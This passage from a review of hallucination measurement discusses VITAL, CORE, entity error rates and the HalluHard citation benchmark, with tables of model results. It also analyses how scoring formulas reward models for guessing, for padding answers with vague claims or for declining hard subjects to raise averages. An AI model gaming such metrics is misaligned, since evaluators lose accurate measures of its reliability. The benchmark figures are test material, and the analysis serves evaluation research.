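| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows arises because one false claim counts for more when there are fewer claims. The original answers had about 22 claims, of which about 4 were vital. One false claim in 22 lowers the score by 4 or 5 points, and one in 4 lowers it by about 25. These figures are close to the drops of 6 and 24 points in the table.

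The flag for unsupported vital claims caught 89.5% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of the originals must have contained real errors, since GPT-4o wrote them and nobody corrected them, so 45% isn't a false alarm rate. Still, a flag alone is weak evidence that someone tampered with an answer.

VITAL worked less well on open-ended requests such as biographies, where about 11 of 29 claims were vital. Making the key fact false lowered vital precision by only 7 points and FActScore by 5. A request for a biography doesn't make the subject's birthplace more important than their occupation.

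Importance and surprisal diverge most when the question is narrow. A chemist's surname is equally improbable whether a user asks who discovered a compound or what the compound is used for, but it is vital to the first question and hardly matters to the second. If the user asks whether the chemist is still alive, "He died" is vital, although it has low surprisal because it is true of many people in history. CORE can exclude irrelevant claims, but it doesn't grade the remaining claims by importance.

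A score could combine the two by weighting each claim by importance, but Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. They tried weights that fall steadily down a ranking of claims, but this assumes that each claim matters strictly more than the next, which they think is usually false.

### Error rates by type of entity

Specific claims usually contain a name, a date or a number. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, calculated which types of entity appear most often in false claims. They used FActScore's method to split model-written descriptions into claims, and tagging software to find the entities in each. The hallucination rate for a type is

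rate = entities of that type in false claims / all entities of that type

The English data were biographies from an existing hallucination benchmark. For Chinese, the researchers had models describe 90 Wikipedia entities, 30 each from little-read, moderately popular and popular articles. Hallucination rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and artefacts (made objects and works).

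The formula counts every entity in a false claim as hallucinated, even the correct ones. If a model writes that Mackenzie Caquatto was born in 1987, both the gymnast's name and the year count as hallucinated, although only the year is false. Short claims tend to repeat the subject's name, so the rate for people partly reflects the error rate for biographies as a whole. HalluEntity's low rate for person names has the opposite bias. Numbers have among the highest rates under both methods, so that result probably doesn't depend on how one counts.

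A specific date or number is also unlikely to be true of a randomly chosen person, so CORE should give it a large weight. When a grader removes obvious claims, the details that models get wrong most often therefore make up a larger share of the claims it checks.

Qiu and colleagues used these patterns to plant errors in true passages, then tested how well 14 models could find them. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese also tended to be better at locating planted errors in Chinese text (correlation 0.83). The graders that score long answers are usually language models too. Graders need a source to read because, if they relied on memory, they would probably be worst at checking the subjects that models know least about.

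### Following citations in HalluHard

A citation can provide that source, but its presence doesn't show that a claim is true. In the FActScore study, Perplexity attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that requires a model to cite sources for its factual claims and checks what those sources contain. The researchers wanted a harder test because the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact, an older set of questions with long answers, was already as low as about 1%. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns.

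For the first three subjects, the grading program takes five claims from each answer. It searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, checking after each round whether it has enough evidence. It can read whole web pages and PDFs, then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

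Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the grader checks each whole answer for invented packages, functions and commands.

The table shows hallucination rates for six of the 17 configurations in the February 2026 paper. Developers have since released stronger models.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
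| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The 84% failure rate on research questions can include true claims, because a claim also fails if the model attributes it to the wrong paper. The average combines the share of claims that fail with the share of whole programming answers that contain an error.

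Models were better at naming a source than at reporting its contents. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without search, 38.6% of its claims had a faulty reference, and 83.9% had content that the source didn't support. Search reduced these to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search reduced faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear on many web pages, while their details often appear only in the full text. This is the same difference as between often-repeated facts and singletons, although the researchers didn't count occurrences in any training data.

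Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later in the same conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn on tasks that required citations but fell in programming, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

The grader agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content judgements. This check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, all on research questions.

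Sampling a fixed number of claims from each answer stops long answers from dominating the total. Fan and colleagues argue that it also stops models from gaining by writing fewer, less informative claims, but it doesn't remove the advantage of vague claims. If four fifths of an answer's claims are obvious, about four fifths of a random sample will be too. Requiring citations probably helps more, since few models would cite a source for a claim as obvious as "Harold was a person".

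In a separate test of 350 short questions, models struggled more with little-known artworks and papers than with invented ones, on which they were more likely to abstain. Jung and Gonen found a correlation between abstaining on invented things and abstaining on rare ones. Both findings can be true, because a model may hold the same rank among models on both tests and still answer far more questions about rare things.

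### Whether rewarding detail rewards guessing

If a score gives more weight to specific claims, a model might name a school when "she went to university" would have been safer. The usual reply is that an unsupported claim still loses points, but the size of the penalty depends on the formula.

Suppose an answer has n claims, of which s are supported, and the model is considering another with a probability q of being true. The expected score becomes

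(s + q) / (n + 1)

If s of an answer's n claims are supported, adding a claim with probability q of being true changes the expected score from s/n to (s + q)/(n + 1), which is higher only if q is greater than s/n. With 7 supported claims out of 10, adding a claim with a 40% chance of being true lowers the expected score from 70% to 67.3%. With 3 out of 10, the same claim raises it from 30% to 30.9%. The break-even probability therefore depends on how good the rest of the answer is, whereas under a fixed penalty for wrong answers it is the same for every answer.

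Giving specific claims more weight in the score wouldn't change this break-even point, but it would make the gain and the loss larger. Suppose an answer's claims weigh 20 bits in total and 14 of those bits are supported, for a score of 70%. Adding "She studied in Italy", with a weight of 3 bits and a 90% chance of being true, raises the expected score to 72.6%. Adding "She studied at the University of Turin" instead, with 8 bits and a 40% chance, lowers it to 61.4%. So the reply to the objection holds for this score, but it fails if the score is the sum of the supported bits, because the guess then adds 3.2 bits on average and the safer claim only 2.7.

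The CORE score is a share of claims and counts each selected claim equally, so it gives a model even less reason to guess at the school. It still favours claims that are just specific enough to be selected.

HalluHard provides some evidence that more detail doesn't always mean more errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at the highest reasoning setting, while its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. But between the low and medium settings, the rate rose from 28.8% to 33.5% as the number of sources rose. Claude Opus 4.5 cited more sources at higher settings, but its hallucination rate barely changed.

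The incentive to guess is greatest for rare subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore for the rarest people was 16%, so any added claim with more than a 16% chance of being true would have raised the score. Declining would have helped more, because FActScore leaves out people the model won't write about. A model that scores 80% on one person and 16% on another averages 48%, but it would average 80% if it declined the second. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a model abstains and how many claims it makes alongside the score.
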